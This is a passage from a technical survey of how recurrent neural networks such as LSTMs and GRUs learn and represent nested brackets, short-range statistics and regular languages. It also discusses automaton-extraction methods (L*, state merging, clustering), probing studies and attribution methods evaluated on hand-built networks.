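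No recurrent method can use much less memory. There are k^m possible full stacks, and prefixes that leave different stacks allow different continuations, so each stack needs its own hidden state. A network with d units of p bits has at most 2^(dp) hidden states, so d must be at least (m log k)/p. For k = 100 and m = 3, there are a million full stacks, and telling them apart takes about 20 bits.

### Other languages at the same cost

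Svete, Chan and Cotterell (2024) show in *On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs* that RNNs can represent many other kinds of rule as efficiently as nesting. Efficiency therefore doesn't favour nesting over those rules. The paper generalises the construction to automata that store a limited number of symbols and update this memory in simple ways. Adding and removing brackets is one example, but the memory doesn't have to behave like a stack.

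An n-gram model fits the same scheme. Each new symbol enters the first slot, the others move down, and the oldest drops out. For an alphabet of 100 symbols, a simple recurrent network can store the last three symbols in 21 units. By the same method, it needs twice as many units, 42, to track brackets of 100 kinds nested up to three deep, because a stack has to support two operations instead of one.

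The result holds only if the network's output layer can produce the required next-symbol probabilities from the stored symbols. An n-gram model can have an unrelated set of probabilities for every context, and the network may then need as many units as there are symbols in the alphabet, so the comparison holds only for models with simpler probabilities.

Svete and colleagues conclude that nothing inherent in recurrent language models favours hierarchical languages, though they don't suggest that such languages are harder to learn than others. Their argument weakens the inference that networks prefer nesting because they can represent it efficiently, since a preference for efficient solutions would favour short windows at least as much. A weaker version of the counter-and-stack view is still possible. Tracking distant brackets, which a short window can't do, might help a network predict the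 text, while the architecture lets it do so efficiently. But then the benefit to prediction explains why the network tracks brackets at all.

### Representing a rule and learning it

The constructions show that suitable weights exist, but they do not show that gradient descent finds them. John Hewitt makes the same distinction in *The Unreasonable Syntactic Expressivity of RNNs*, a blog post about the bounded stack. He suspects that real networks combine surface statistics with stack-like behaviour. Neither Svete and colleagues nor Nowak and colleagues address learning.

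In a small experiment in the paper on bounded stacks, Hewitt and colleagues trained LSTMs as language models on strings of brackets, with 2, 8, 32 or 128 kinds of bracket and a maximum nesting depth of three or five. Each network had exactly the number of units their formula gives. After 20 million training symbols, the average error in the probability of the correct closing bracket was below 0.0001, including on strings up to twice as long as any in training.

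In the largest task, which had 128 kinds of bracket and a depth of five, there are about 34 billion possible full stacks, and the training data contained fewer than one in a thousand of them. The LSTM, which had 100 units, must therefore have reused what it learned about individual brackets instead of learning a separate response to each stack. However, the test strings were no deeper than the training strings, and the researchers didn't check whether the trained networks used the slots and gates described in the construction.

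Suzgun and colleagues reported that LSTMs failed on two kinds of nested bracket, but their networks had four units, which in Hewitt's construction is enough for a depth of only two. Strings of 50 symbols can nest 25 deep. The experiment shows that very small LSTMs don't learn unrestricted nesting, but it gives little evidence about larger networks on shallow text.

Trained networks can also do more than theory predicts. In 2019, Merrill's simple recurrent network with two units learned to count long runs, although a saturated network of that size can't.

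When trained on the same data, LSTMs became more accurate counters than GRUs in both sets of experiments, as the units' equations would suggest. This is the clearest evidence that the type of unit influences what a network learns. An LSTM trained on nested brackets also seemed to count in a complicated way, although counting can't solve that task.

Such results are harder to get from ordinary text. Hewitt's formula implies that 33 LSTM units can store three nested environments, drawn from up to 16 kinds, if the rest of the network has already recognised their names. Karpathy's LaTeX network almost certainly had many more units, so a lack of memory is unlikely to explain why it closed a proof as a lemma.

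## The view that short-range statistics explain most of it

According to the fourth explanation, recurrent networks wrote convincing code and markup mostly without counters, stacks or any interesting automaton. The next symbol in such text usually depends on the few symbols before it, so a network that has learned which short sequences are common will produce output that looks formal. *On the Naturalness of Software* gives the example of a loop that begins `for (i = 0; i < 10`, which most programmers would continue with `; i++) {`. A model that has memorised this sequence closes the parenthesis correctly without recording that one was open.

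The same paper measured how well n-gram models predict the tokens of ten Java projects. The loss on held-out code fell steeply with more context, then levelled off at sequences of three or four tokens. For some projects it dropped below 2 bits per token, while for English it stayed just under 8. These results show that a model can predict code fairly well from only the previous two or three tokens. They don't prove that distant tokens are irrelevant, because long sequences rarely repeat exactly and an n-gram model can't learn much from them.

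Much of the difference in predictability between code and English comes from syntax. *Natural Software Revisited* (Rahman, Palani and Rigby, 2019) found that code was only slightly more predictable than English once syntax tokens were removed. The symbols that make code look formal therefore seem to be among the easiest to predict from their neighbours.

Hellendoorn and Devanbu (2017) reported in *Are Deep Neural Networks the Best Choice for Modeling Source Code?* that carefully adapted n-gram models could outperform LSTMs on source code, although the n-gram models also drew on a wider range of nearby code. Karpathy and colleagues compared the errors of their best LSTM with those of the best fixed-window models and found that most errors were common to all the models.

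### Goldberg's n-gram models

Within days of Karpathy's blog post, Goldberg argued in *The unreasonable effectiveness of Character-level Language Models* (2015) that short-range statistics explain most of the networks' prose output. He used about the simplest n-gram model possible. Some 30 lines of Python count how often each character follows each sequence of n characters and turn the counts into probabilities. In Karpathy's Shakespeare file, "t" always follows "Firs", and "w" follows "ello" 82% of the time. A character that never follows a given sequence in the file gets a probability of zero after that sequence.

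The output already resembled English with four characters of context, and it was laid out as a play with speakers' names in capitals. Goldberg judged the output with seven or ten characters of context to be as good as the Shakespeare from Karpathy's network.

Linux kernel code needed more context. Goldberg called the output with ten characters of context "pretty much junk", and with fifteen it still jumped abruptly between topics. With twenty, it looked much like kernel code. Because the model never produces an unseen continuation, every run of 21 characters in the body of its output also occurs in the training file. Brackets that close within a few characters usually match because the model copies them together. One sample contains a complete function with correct indentation and every bracket matched. The function is declared void but returns 0, a mistake that Karpathy's network also made.

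Longer stretches of the output contain syntax errors. In a sample of 5,000 characters, one function declaration has an unclosed parenthesis and another has an extra closing one. Goldberg concluded that even with twenty characters of context, the model was far from keeping brackets and indentation in order.

Karpathy's C samples still impressed Goldberg because they had consistent indentation, nested brackets, and comments that both started and ended, none of which a model that sees only a short window of text can guarantee. He noted that an n-gram model could also track an open parenthesis if someone thought to add that information to its context, whereas the LSTM seemed to have learned to do this from the text alone.

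Goldberg made this judgement on the condition that the samples were not cherry-picked, but Karpathy had chosen the excerpts, and a few of their parentheses don't match. The comparison also favoured Karpathy's network, which had 474 MB of kernel code, about 76 times the 6.2 MB that Goldberg's model had. More text would have made longer windows usable, but a window would have to span a whole block to match its opening and closing braces reliably.

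### A built-in preference for recent symbols

A recurrent network can in principle remember a symbol indefinitely, but before training it usually behaves much like a model with a short window. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňusková (2004), in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, traced this to the common practice of starting with small random weights. At each step, multiplying the old hidden state by these weights shrinks any difference between two hidden states, and the activation function does not enlarge it, so the update is what mathematicians call a contraction.

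Suppose that one step multiplies the distance between two hidden states by at most C, where C is below 1. If two different prefixes then continue with the same r symbols, the distance between their hidden states obeys

distance after r symbols ≤ C^r × distance before

With C = 0.5, a difference shrinks to at most 0.5^10 = 1/1024 of its original size after ten symbols, and to at most about a millionth after twenty. Prefixes with the same recent symbols therefore end up close together, however differently they began.

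A definite memory machine is one whose output depends only on a fixed number of recent symbols. In *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines* (2003), Hammer and Tiňo proved that these machines can approximate any recurrent network with a contracting update as closely as desired, on strings of any length, and that such networks can simulate any definite memory machine.

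A contraction implies a short memory only if it is strong, because the required window grows quickly as C approaches 1. Suppose all hidden states lie within a distance of 1 of each other, and the output never changes by more than the hidden state does. To match the network's output to within 0.01, a window model needs the last 7 symbols if C is 0.5, the last 44 if C is 0.9, and the last 459 if C is 0.99.

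LSTMs also start out relying mostly on recent characters. Karpathy and colleagues drew all their initial weights from between −0.08 and 0.08. The input to each forget gate was therefore close to zero, which puts a sigmoid gate near 0.5, so at first every memory cell lost about half its content at each character. Training must have raised the gates that stayed above 0.9 in the trained networks. This early reliance on recent characters also fits the order in which the LSTMs learned, since their predictions at first resembled those of networks given only one to four characters.

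Training does not always remove the preference. *Implicit Bias of Linear RNNs* (2021) analyses recurrent networks without nonlinear activation functions, in a regime where training barely changes the weights. Under these conditions, gradient descent favours solutions that rely on short contexts.

### An automaton before training

This grouping by recent symbols can make an untrained network look as if it contains an automaton. Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén, in *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections*, describe a type of network simple enough to work through by hand. With a single unit and a contraction factor of 0.5, its update is

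h_t = 0.5 h_(t−1) + 0.5 x_t

where x_t is the current symbol, 0 or 1. If the hidden state starts at 0, the last two symbols determine which quarter of the range from 0 to 1 it falls in.

| Last two symbols | Hidden state | Example with an even number of 1s | Example with an odd number of 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 to 0.25 | 1100 gives 0.1875 | 1000 gives 0.0625 |
| 10 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0110 gives 0.375 | 0010 gives 0.25 |
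| 01 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 1001 gives 0.5625 | 1101 gives 0.6875 |
| 11 | 0.75 to 1 | 0011 gives 0.75 | 1011 gives 0.8125 |

Each symbol sends every hidden state in one quarter to the same next quarter. For example, reading a 0 takes every state in the top quarter to a value between 0.375 and 0.5, which is in the quarter for strings ending in 10. The four quarters therefore form a four-state automaton, even though the network is untrained. The automaton records only the last two symbols, and each of its states mixes even and odd strings, so it is useless for parity. It would work for a language in which the last two symbols determine whether a string belongs.

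Clusters of hidden states are weak evidence that a network has learned a grammar, because they also appear in untrained networks. Tiňo and colleagues credit Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, who trained networks on the Reber grammar, with first reporting this.

To measure what training adds, Tiňo and colleagues built predictors from untrained networks. They ran a training sequence through a simple recurrent network with 16 units and random weights, grouped its hidden states into up to 300 clusters, and counted how often each symbol followed each cluster. They compared these predictors with trained networks and with n-gram models that use longer contexts only where the data support them.

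One test sequence recorded changes in the intensity of a chaotic laser, reduced to four symbols. The other came from a nested language in which a run of 1s and 2s is followed by matching 3s and 4s in reverse order, like opening brackets followed by their closing brackets. The table gives the loss, scaled so that guessing uniformly among four symbols scores 1.

| Predictor | Laser | Nested language |
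|---|---|---|
| Variable-length n-gram model | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Clusters from untrained networks | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Trained networks | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Lowest possible loss | Unknown | 0.477 |

On the laser data, training improved the loss by only 0.03. On the nested language, the untrained networks already achieved about 61% of the possible improvement over uniform guessing, and training raised this to about 92%. More than half the strings in that language had only two or four symbols, which helps a predictor with a short memory. But the trained networks still clearly did better than either short-memory model, as expected, since no fixed window can handle that language.

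### LSTMs trained on bracket grammars

The view becomes much stronger if LSTMs rely on statistics even where a simple rule would give perfect predictions. Sennhauser and Berwick (2018) tested this in *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars*, using a million strings of square and curly brackets, each 100 characters long. The LSTM read the beginning of a string, stopping just before a closing bracket, and had to predict whether that bracket would be square or curly. Random guessing would be wrong half the time.

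The researchers used half the strings for training and half for testing. The error rate was about 1% with 20 hidden units and 0.38% with 50. They sorted the test cases by distance (the length of the text between the closing bracket and its partner) and by the deepest nesting within that text. The greatest distance and depth that a network could handle with at most 5% error grew only with the logarithm of the number of units, so each further increase in depth multiplied the number of units required. The trained networks therefore used their units less efficiently than the bounded-stack construction of Hewitt and colleagues, in which an LSTM needs only two more units for each level of nesting with two kinds of bracket.

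In another experiment, Sennhauser and Berwick trained networks only on distances of 2, 6, 10, 14 and so on, then also tested them on the distances in between. With 10 hidden units, the error rate on the omitted distances was on average 5.4 times as high as on the trained ones. When they left out every other nesting depth instead, it was 5.9 times as high. For larger networks, it was 8 to 14 times as high. Training only on short distances or shallow nesting gave much worse results on longer distances or deeper nesting.

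Sennhauser and Berwick concluded that the LSTMs had learned a statistical approximation to the grammar rather than its rules. Their best evidence comes from the distances omitted from training. An imperfect stack whose contents fade over time would also fail on long distances, but it should do better at a distance of 4 than at 6, whether or not 4 appeared in training. The ratios can make the failure sound worse than it was, though. A 2% error rate that grows by a factor of 5.4 reaches only about 11%, which is far better than guessing.

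Their probes of the hidden state are also evidence against the simplest form of the short-range view. In an LSTM with 20 units, a probe could recover the type of the fourth-to-last bracket with an error below 1.8% if that bracket was still needed for a later prediction. If its pair had already closed, the error was 33%. A model that stores the last few symbols would retain both equally well. The LSTM discarded closed pairs and kept open brackets, as a machine with a stack does, though imperfectly.

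LSTMs have done better in other experiments. *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2021) describes a study in which they achieved nearly perfect accuracy at large distances and depths, although the researchers who ran it also doubted that the networks had learned the underlying grammar.

### Where short-range statistics fall short

The LSTM had an advantage in predicting closing braces in kernel code when the opening brace was more than 20 characters back. A 20-character window can't account for that advantage, even if the LSTM was tracking indentation rather than the braces themselves.

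Parity is a cleaner case, because every symbol affects the answer, however many symbols follow it. The strings 0 and 1 have opposite parity, and they still do after any number of 0s is added to the end of both. If each update halved the difference between the network's two hidden states, a few hundred 0s would make them indistinguishable in 32-bit arithmetic. The parity network of van Rossem and Saxe was accurate on strings of 10,000 symbols, so training must have replaced its initial contracting update with one that preserves the difference between odd and even.

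In that experiment, the initial preference for recent symbols even helped the network learn the rule, since networks that started with large weights did not merge their states into an automaton. A network that starts with a bias towards short memory can therefore learn an exact rule with unlimited memory.

### How much the view explains

Short-range statistics explain most of what made the prose samples look impressive, as Goldberg's Shakespeare shows. For code, the losses reported by Karpathy and colleagues allow a rough estimate. The loss on kernel code fell from 2.702 with one character of context to 0.840 with the best LSTM. An n-gram model with five characters of context achieved 86% of that reduction, and one with twenty achieved 97%. The LSTM may have made its predictions differently, but nearby text was enough to achieve nearly all of its average accuracy.

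The last 3% matters disproportionately for well-formed output. The LSTM's largest gains over the 20-character model were on structural characters such as braces, parentheses and indentation, and a compiler rejects a program for one missing brace. Short-range statistics can account for correct keywords, punctuation and brackets that close within a few characters, but not for a block that stays open over many lines and closes in the right place, unless nearby indentation or a familiar ending makes that place predictable.

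## Is the automaton in the network or in the extraction method?

The merging view relies on automata extracted from trained networks. But the hidden states of an untrained network can also form a working automaton, and most extraction procedures return an automaton whatever the network is like. An extracted automaton is therefore evidence about the network only if it doesn't depend too heavily on the researcher's choices during extraction.

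### Dividing the space of hidden states

Lee Giles and others published an early version of the standard extraction method in 1992, and Christian Omlin and Giles developed it further in 1996. They used second-order networks, in which each input symbol in effect selects its own weight matrix. After training, they cut the range of every hidden unit into q equal intervals. With d hidden units, this divides the space of hidden states into q^d boxes, and each box counts as one state of the automaton.

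The procedure starts in the box that contains the initial hidden state. It feeds the network each symbol of the alphabet and records which box the new hidden state falls into. It then does the same from every new box, and stops wherever it reaches a box it has already visited. Boxes in which the network accepts become accepting states, and a standard algorithm merges redundant states. Omlin and Giles justified the method by arguing that the network is continuous, so nearby hidden states should lead to nearby next states.

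One hidden state determines the label and transitions of its whole box. If a box contains hidden states that behave differently, the automaton depends on which of them the search reached first. Smaller boxes reduce this problem, but their number grows very quickly. In *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022) tried the coarsest possible division, with two intervals per unit, on LSTMs and GRUs trained on random regular languages. Even their smallest networks had 2^50 boxes, or about 10^15. The languages needed only five or ten states, but some of the extracted automata had grown to about 100,000 states after 500 seconds and still had no complete path for most long strings. The automata nearly always agreed with the network on the strings they covered, but Weiss and colleagues note that this may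 be because each hidden state had a box to itself.

Later researchers often replaced the boxes with clusters. The k-means algorithm, for example, sorts a sample of hidden states into k groups around k centres. Clustering gives much smaller automata, but researchers have to choose k, usually by trying several values and keeping the automaton that agrees best with the network.

### Kolen's objection

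In *Fool's Gold*, a 1993 conference paper, John Kolen criticized the whole approach of extracting automata from networks. He argued that the extracted machine can be an artifact of how the researcher divides up a continuous system, and that different divisions of the same system yield different machines.

The extracted automaton can depend on the extraction method. For example, the untrained one-unit network with the update h_t = 0.5 h_(t−1) + 0.5 x_t has a range from 0 to 1, and dividing that range in three different ways gives three different machines.

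| Division | States | What the state records |
|---|---|---|
| Halves | 2 | The last symbol |
| Thirds | 3 | A count from 0 to 2, which 1 raises and 0 lowers |
| Quarters | 4 | The last two symbols |

In each case, every symbol sends all the hidden states in a region to the same next region, so every machine always gives the correct next region. Yet the machines look like different kinds of device. Dividing the hidden states into halves or quarters gives n-gram models, while dividing them into thirds gives a counter that stops at its limits. If 1 stands for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one, a researcher looking for a record of nesting depth would find it in the counter.

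The counter keeps a difference that soon almost vanishes in the network. The string 1 leaves the counter at 1 and the string 11 leaves it at 2. If both strings continue with 0101 and so on, the two counts stay one apart forever, but the gap between the network's corresponding hidden states halves with every symbol. The counter preserves the difference only because a boundary happens to run between those hidden states.

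Kolen also pointed to systems that are sensitive to initial conditions, in which small differences grow. Two hidden states in the same region can then end up far apart after enough symbols, so a machine that describes the system well on short strings will fail on longer ones.

### Learning from the network's answers

Weiss and colleagues, who first described their method in 2018, changed the role of the division. They used L\*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning an automaton from a teacher. The teacher must determine whether any given string is in the language and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies. A trained network can serve as the teacher for the first kind of question, because running it on a string shows whether it accepts that string.

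Suppose the network has learned parity. L\* first tests the empty string, 0 and 1. The network rejects the first two and accepts 1, so 1 needs its own state. L\* then tests 10 and 11. The network accepts 10, as it does 1, and rejects 11, as it does the empty string. Every extension now behaves like a prefix that already has a state, so L\* proposes the two-state parity automaton after testing only five short strings.

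Checking the proposed automaton is harder, because nobody can run the network on every string. For this step, Weiss and colleagues do divide the hidden states into regions, but they split a region only when it causes a contradiction. Suppose there is only one region at first. The method runs the automaton and the network side by side. The empty string leaves the automaton in Even and 1 leaves it in Odd, but both leave the network in the same region. Either the automaton should not separate the two strings or the region is too large. The network rejects the empty string and accepts 1, so the region is too large. The method fits a boundary that splits it, then starts the search again.

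Suppose training went wrong and the network accepts only strings with exactly one 1. It gives the same answers as a parity network on the five strings above, so L\* proposes the same automaton. But when the search reaches 111, the automaton accepts and the network rejects. This counterexample shows that the empty string and 11, which had shared a state, lead to different answers when a 1 follows, so L\* adds that continuation to its tests.

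| Prefix | Network accepts it | Network accepts it with another 1 added |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | No | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | No |
| 11 | No | No |

The three different rows give three states, and the resulting automaton is correct for this network.

The search could have missed 111. If the hidden state after 11 had fallen into the same region as the initial one, the search would have gone no further and wrongly accepted the parity automaton. Weiss and colleagues therefore make the first split much finer, along ten dimensions of the hidden state, and in most experiments also try 100 random short strings before accepting a proposal. Without either precaution, the method usually accepted its first proposal for the random languages, and the automata agreed with the networks on only about 55% to 75% of strings. Even with the precautions, acceptance doesn't prove that the automaton and the network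 agree on every string.

L\* largely answers Kolen's objection. Each state of an L\* automaton exists because the network gave different answers to particular strings. A bad division of the hidden-state space can hide a counterexample, but it cannot add a state. L\* always proposes the smallest automaton consistent with the answers so far, and a regular language has only one smallest automaton, so two researchers who search thoroughly enough will get the same machine. If the one-unit network accepts whenever its hidden state is at least 0.5, L\* returns the two-state machine for the last symbol. It never returns the counter, because the counter's middle region contains both accepted strings, such as 1, and rejected ones, such as 110.

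An L\* automaton describes only the network's behaviour, so it does not show how the network computes its output. Even a network that determined parity by counting every 1 would yield the two-state automaton.

### The Tomita languages

Most researchers in this field test their methods on seven small languages that Masaru Tomita introduced in 1982. The state counts in the table exclude the dead-end state for strings that can no longer become valid.

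| Language | Strings it contains | States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only 1s | 1 |
| 2 | Any number of repetitions of 10 | 2 |
| 3 | No odd run of 1s followed later by an odd run of 0s | 4 |
| 4 | No 000 | 3 |
| 5 | An even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 |
| 6 | Number of 0s minus number of 1s divisible by 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, where any run may be empty | 4 |

Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU with 50 units on each of the seven languages and extracted the correct automaton every time, in less than a second each. These automata are easy to extract, though. L\* also succeeded on all seven when its counterexamples came only from random strings.

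A harder test used 30 random languages and 180 two-layer networks. When a network made no errors on test strings, the automaton extracted from it agreed with it on every string tried, including strings of 1,000 symbols. Larger networks often gave smaller automata. For the ten-state languages, LSTMs with 500 units gave automata with exactly ten states. LSTMs with 50 units had learned the languages less well, and their automata averaged 68 states.

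The comparison with k-means illustrates Kolen's worry. LSTMs with 100 units made no test errors on one group of five-state languages. The L\* automata matched these LSTMs perfectly, but the k-means automata agreed with them on only about 81% of strings. A researcher who had used only k-means might have concluded that the LSTMs hadn't learned their languages. K-means did almost perfectly on GRUs trained on the same languages, and Weiss and colleagues don't explain the difference.

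### Errors behind perfect scores

Because L\* searches for disagreements, it also finds mistakes that ordinary test sets miss. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM to recognise balanced parentheses mixed with letters. Both correctly classified all of their roughly 44,600 training strings, which included nesting up to 11 deep. Extraction produced a series of automata that were correct to increasing depths, up to eight. For the GRU, the method then found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. With only random strings as counterexamples, extraction reached a depth of only two for the GRU and three for the LSTM in the same 400 seconds, and it found no such error.

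Another LSTM was trained to recognise simple email addresses, and made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the extraction method found that the network accepted 5x.nem, which starts with a digit, has no @ sign and has an invalid ending. No small automaton described what the network had learned. The best candidate had 134 states, and its agreement with the network on the training strings was close to chance. The correct rule has a compact automaton, so the failed extraction was evidence that the network had learned something else.

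These networks learned from labelled strings. To apply L\* to a language model instead, Weiss and colleagues count a string as accepted if every symbol in it, and the end marker, has a predicted probability above a threshold. They trained a GRU to predict the next symbol in strings with three kinds of nested bracket and three neutral letters. With a threshold of 0.01, successive automata added combinations of brackets one at a time, until the number of states jumped from 26 to 47. The larger automaton had picked up the GRU's errors, one of the shortest of which was accepting [([a]]), where the brackets cross.

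Choosing a threshold gives the observer back some of the freedom that L\* removed. A different threshold defines a different set of accepted strings, and so possibly a different automaton, for the same network.

### Merging states after training

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, take an approach closer to the merging view. They run the trained network on a few hundred short strings and build a tree with one state for every prefix. They then merge two states if the network accepts both prefixes or rejects both, and its hidden states for the two prefixes point in nearly the same direction. Finally, they reduce the result to the smallest equivalent automaton.

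Extraction from simple recurrent networks of 100 units recovered the correct automaton for the first six Tomita languages in every run, and for the seventh in three runs out of five. The result depends on how similar two hidden states must be to be merged. For the second language, a very loose criterion merged too many states and left a machine that accepts only the empty string. A somewhat tighter one gave a nearly minimal correct automaton, and a very strict one gave a correct automaton with many redundant states. The researcher's choice of criterion therefore affects the number of states before the final reduction, but the automaton accepts the same language over a fairly wide range of criteria.

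Merrill and Tsilivis also held their extraction method fixed and varied the network. All their networks reached perfect accuracy within one or two passes through the training data. As training continued, the number of states before reduction tended to fall for the first six languages, with occasional sharp rises. On the sixth language, extraction from a network trained for 20 passes needed far fewer strings than from the same network after two, although both were perfectly accurate. The change must therefore have come from the network, which fits the automata that van Rossem and Saxe read out during training. Merrill and Tsilivis suggest saturation as a possible cause, because the weights grew as training continued.

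Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) extend the merging method to networks that read numbers instead of letters in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their lattice automata have transitions labelled with intervals, such as "any number from 0 to 10". In the Tomita languages, they replaced one letter with non-negative numbers and the other with negative numbers. The extracted automata agreed completely with the networks on all seven languages and had the same number of states as the originals. These results replace those of an earlier version that had programming errors. The method needs the inputs to be divided in advance, and it cannot build a faithful automaton if the division is too coarse.

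In the 2024 paper *Opening the AI Black Box*, Eric Michaud and others tried to extract Python programs, not just automata, from small recurrent networks trained on 62 algorithmic tasks. They looked for hidden states that lay on a regular grid, represented those states as whole numbers, and searched for formulas that reproduced the network's updates on those numbers. This worked for 32 of the 62 tasks. A short formula is less likely than a table of transitions to fit by accident, because the same few operations have to be right for every state.

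### Comparison with the true states

When researchers generate the training strings from a known automaton, they can compare the network's hidden states directly with the automaton's states. Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) did this in *Representing Formal Languages* for about 500 regular languages whose smallest automata had up to 14 states. They trained a probe on each network to predict the automaton's current state from the hidden state. Accuracy was not especially high and was lower for larger automata, and nonlinear probes did no better than linear ones.

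The probes did much better when they only had to identify groups of states. Michalenko and colleagues repeatedly merged whichever two automaton states would improve accuracy most, and a few merges were usually enough to reach 90%. The groups often made sense. In a language of simple email addresses, the probe confused the states for reading letters before and after the @ sign. In a language of dates, it confused states at the same position in the string.

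This looks like a blurred version of the automaton, but it is hard to interpret. Merging states always raises accuracy because it makes classification easier, although merging them at random helped less. A network that gave both email prefixes the same hidden state would have to make mistakes, since only one of them still needs an @ sign. Either the networks made such mistakes, or they kept the distinction in a form that the probes couldn't read reliably.

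Differences in training may explain part of the result. Michalenko and colleagues used 1,000 strings per language. In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023), Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues used 50,000 and trained until the networks made no validation errors for three passes in a row. They analysed 1,350 networks on 59 languages with up to 12 states. In 91% of these networks, a linear classifier separated the hidden states perfectly by automaton state, at least on the sample used to fit it.

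That classifier had access to the correct states. Recovering them by clustering hidden states without that information is harder. With eight clusters per true state, k-means produced perfect clusterings in 58% of the networks, meaning that no cluster contained hidden states from more than one automaton state. It needed at least four clusters per true state to do reasonably well, so the networks typically used more states than the smallest automaton. When Muškardin and colleagues built automata from perfect clusterings and minimised them, they got the true automata.

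Another clustering method, mean shift, was perfect in 1,331 of the 1,350 networks. But it sometimes found as many as 1,500 clusters among about 2,500 hidden states, and a cluster with one or two members can hardly mix hidden states that belong to different true states. The 10^15 boxes have the same problem. The k-means result is more persuasive because the number of clusters was fixed at a small multiple of the true number of states. The three networks followed through training are also persuasive, because their clusters matched the true states better as accuracy rose.

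Muškardin and colleagues also cite Wang and others, who found that the automata they extracted classified long strings more accurately than the networks they came from. Such an automaton can't be a complete description of its network. The extraction method corrects the network by rounding every hidden state to its cluster, which removes small errors before they build up.

### How hidden states store sequences

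A list of automaton states is a poor description of a network that has to remember a whole sequence, just as it was for variable names. It is more useful to ask how the network's hidden state combines the letters with their positions.

Simply adding up one vector per letter would lose the order. A tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, solves this by pairing each item with its role, such as "first" or "second". The item and the role each have a vector, and multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other gives a matrix. The matrices for all the pairs are then added together. With A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), first = (1, 0) and second = (0, 1), the sequence AB becomes the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and BA becomes the one with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). In general,

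h = W (f_1 ⊗ r_1 + f_2 ⊗ r_2 + …) + b

where each f is an item's vector, each r is a role's vector, ⊗ is the multiplication just described, and W and b turn the sum into an ordinary hidden state.

Thomas McCoy and others introduced a test for this structure in 2019, in *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations*. They fitted the formula to the vectors a trained recurrent encoder produced, then gave the network's own decoder the formula's output in place of the real vector. If the decoder still gives the right answer, the formula has captured what the decoder uses. The formula worked well for networks that processed artificial sequences. But for four models trained to encode natural sentences, treating a sentence as an unordered collection of words worked almost as well as any more structured scheme.

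McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, apply the method to a wider range of networks, including seven large language models. One example is a pair of GRUs that reverses lists of letters. All ten trained copies reversed unseen lists perfectly, so the vector passed from one GRU to the other must have contained both the letters and their order. Replacing the internal vectors with ones computed from the formula changed the outputs little or not at all across the networks they studied. They also used the formula to edit vectors. After a language model processed "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the subject's role to the object's, and the model then behaved as if the sentence had described a clever lawyer.

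The formula doesn't specify how the roles are arranged, which affects what a probe can find. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and others trained GRUs to repeat a sequence, and found that the smallest ones distinguished positions by magnitude, while larger ones gave each position its own directions. In simplified form, the smallest GRUs store the first item at full size, the second at a tenth of its size, and the third at a hundredth, much as the digits 3, 1 and 4 combine into 3.14. To read the sequence back, the network identifies the largest component, subtracts it, and continues with what remains. Siegelmann and Sontag used a similar scheme, but with a longer range, to store a stack in the digits of a single number.

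A linear probe can't isolate the third item in such a layered code because all the items lie along the same directions, so its failure wouldn't show that the network had lost the item. Csordás and others confirmed the layered code by fitting a scaling factor for each position and using these factors to replace individual items. The network then repeated the edited sequence.

### An automaton that attribution methods missed

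Kolen was concerned with methods that find a machine where there is none. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, found the opposite error. Attribution methods give each input symbol a score for how much it contributed to a network's output. Nobody knows the correct scores for a trained network, so Hao set the weights of four LSTMs by hand and applied five popular methods to them.

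Two of the LSTMs solve the same task, deciding whether a string contains an a followed at any later point by a b, or one of three similar pairs. One network uses counters, and the other implements a finite automaton, with a unit for each combination of state and latest symbol. Both always answer correctly. In the string aacb, the answer depends on the two a's and the b, but not the c. Yet when explaining the automaton network's correct answers, three of the five explanation methods gave a score only to the last symbol, a fourth showed no clear pattern, and the fifth often marked the wrong symbols.

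Hao measured the failure by repeatedly deleting the symbol with the highest score until none of the pairs remained. The best possible choice of symbols requires deleting about 43% of a string, and random choice requires about 96%. On the automaton network, four of the methods required deleting 95% or 96%, so their scores were no more useful than random choice. The fifth, which measures how the output changes when a symbol is blanked out, required 53%. On the counter network, the best method required 48%.

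The two networks give identical answers, so the difference comes entirely from how they compute those answers. In a network that implements an automaton, the current state summarises all earlier symbols and the units are nearly saturated, so small changes to an early symbol barely affect the output. A heatmap that highlights only the latest symbol could therefore come from a network that uses a short window or from one that contains a perfect automaton.

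### Which evidence meets the objection

Agreement between extraction methods confirms which language the network recognises, but it is weak evidence of how many states the network uses. L\*, state merging and lattice automata all return the same machines for the Tomita languages. Each regular language has only one smallest automaton, so any methods that describe an accurate network correctly must agree once they have removed redundant states. Before that step, the number of states still varies with the method and its settings.

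Testing on new strings is stronger, because if the automaton were only a product of how the researcher divided up the hidden states, there would be no reason to expect it to predict the network's answers on strings not used to build it. The tests have to search for disagreements between the automaton and the network, as L\* does, since random strings missed the errors in the bracket and email networks. If a thorough search finds no disagreements, Kolen's objection no longer applies to the claim that the network follows the automaton's rule, though it still applies to the claim that the hidden states are organised as the automaton's states.

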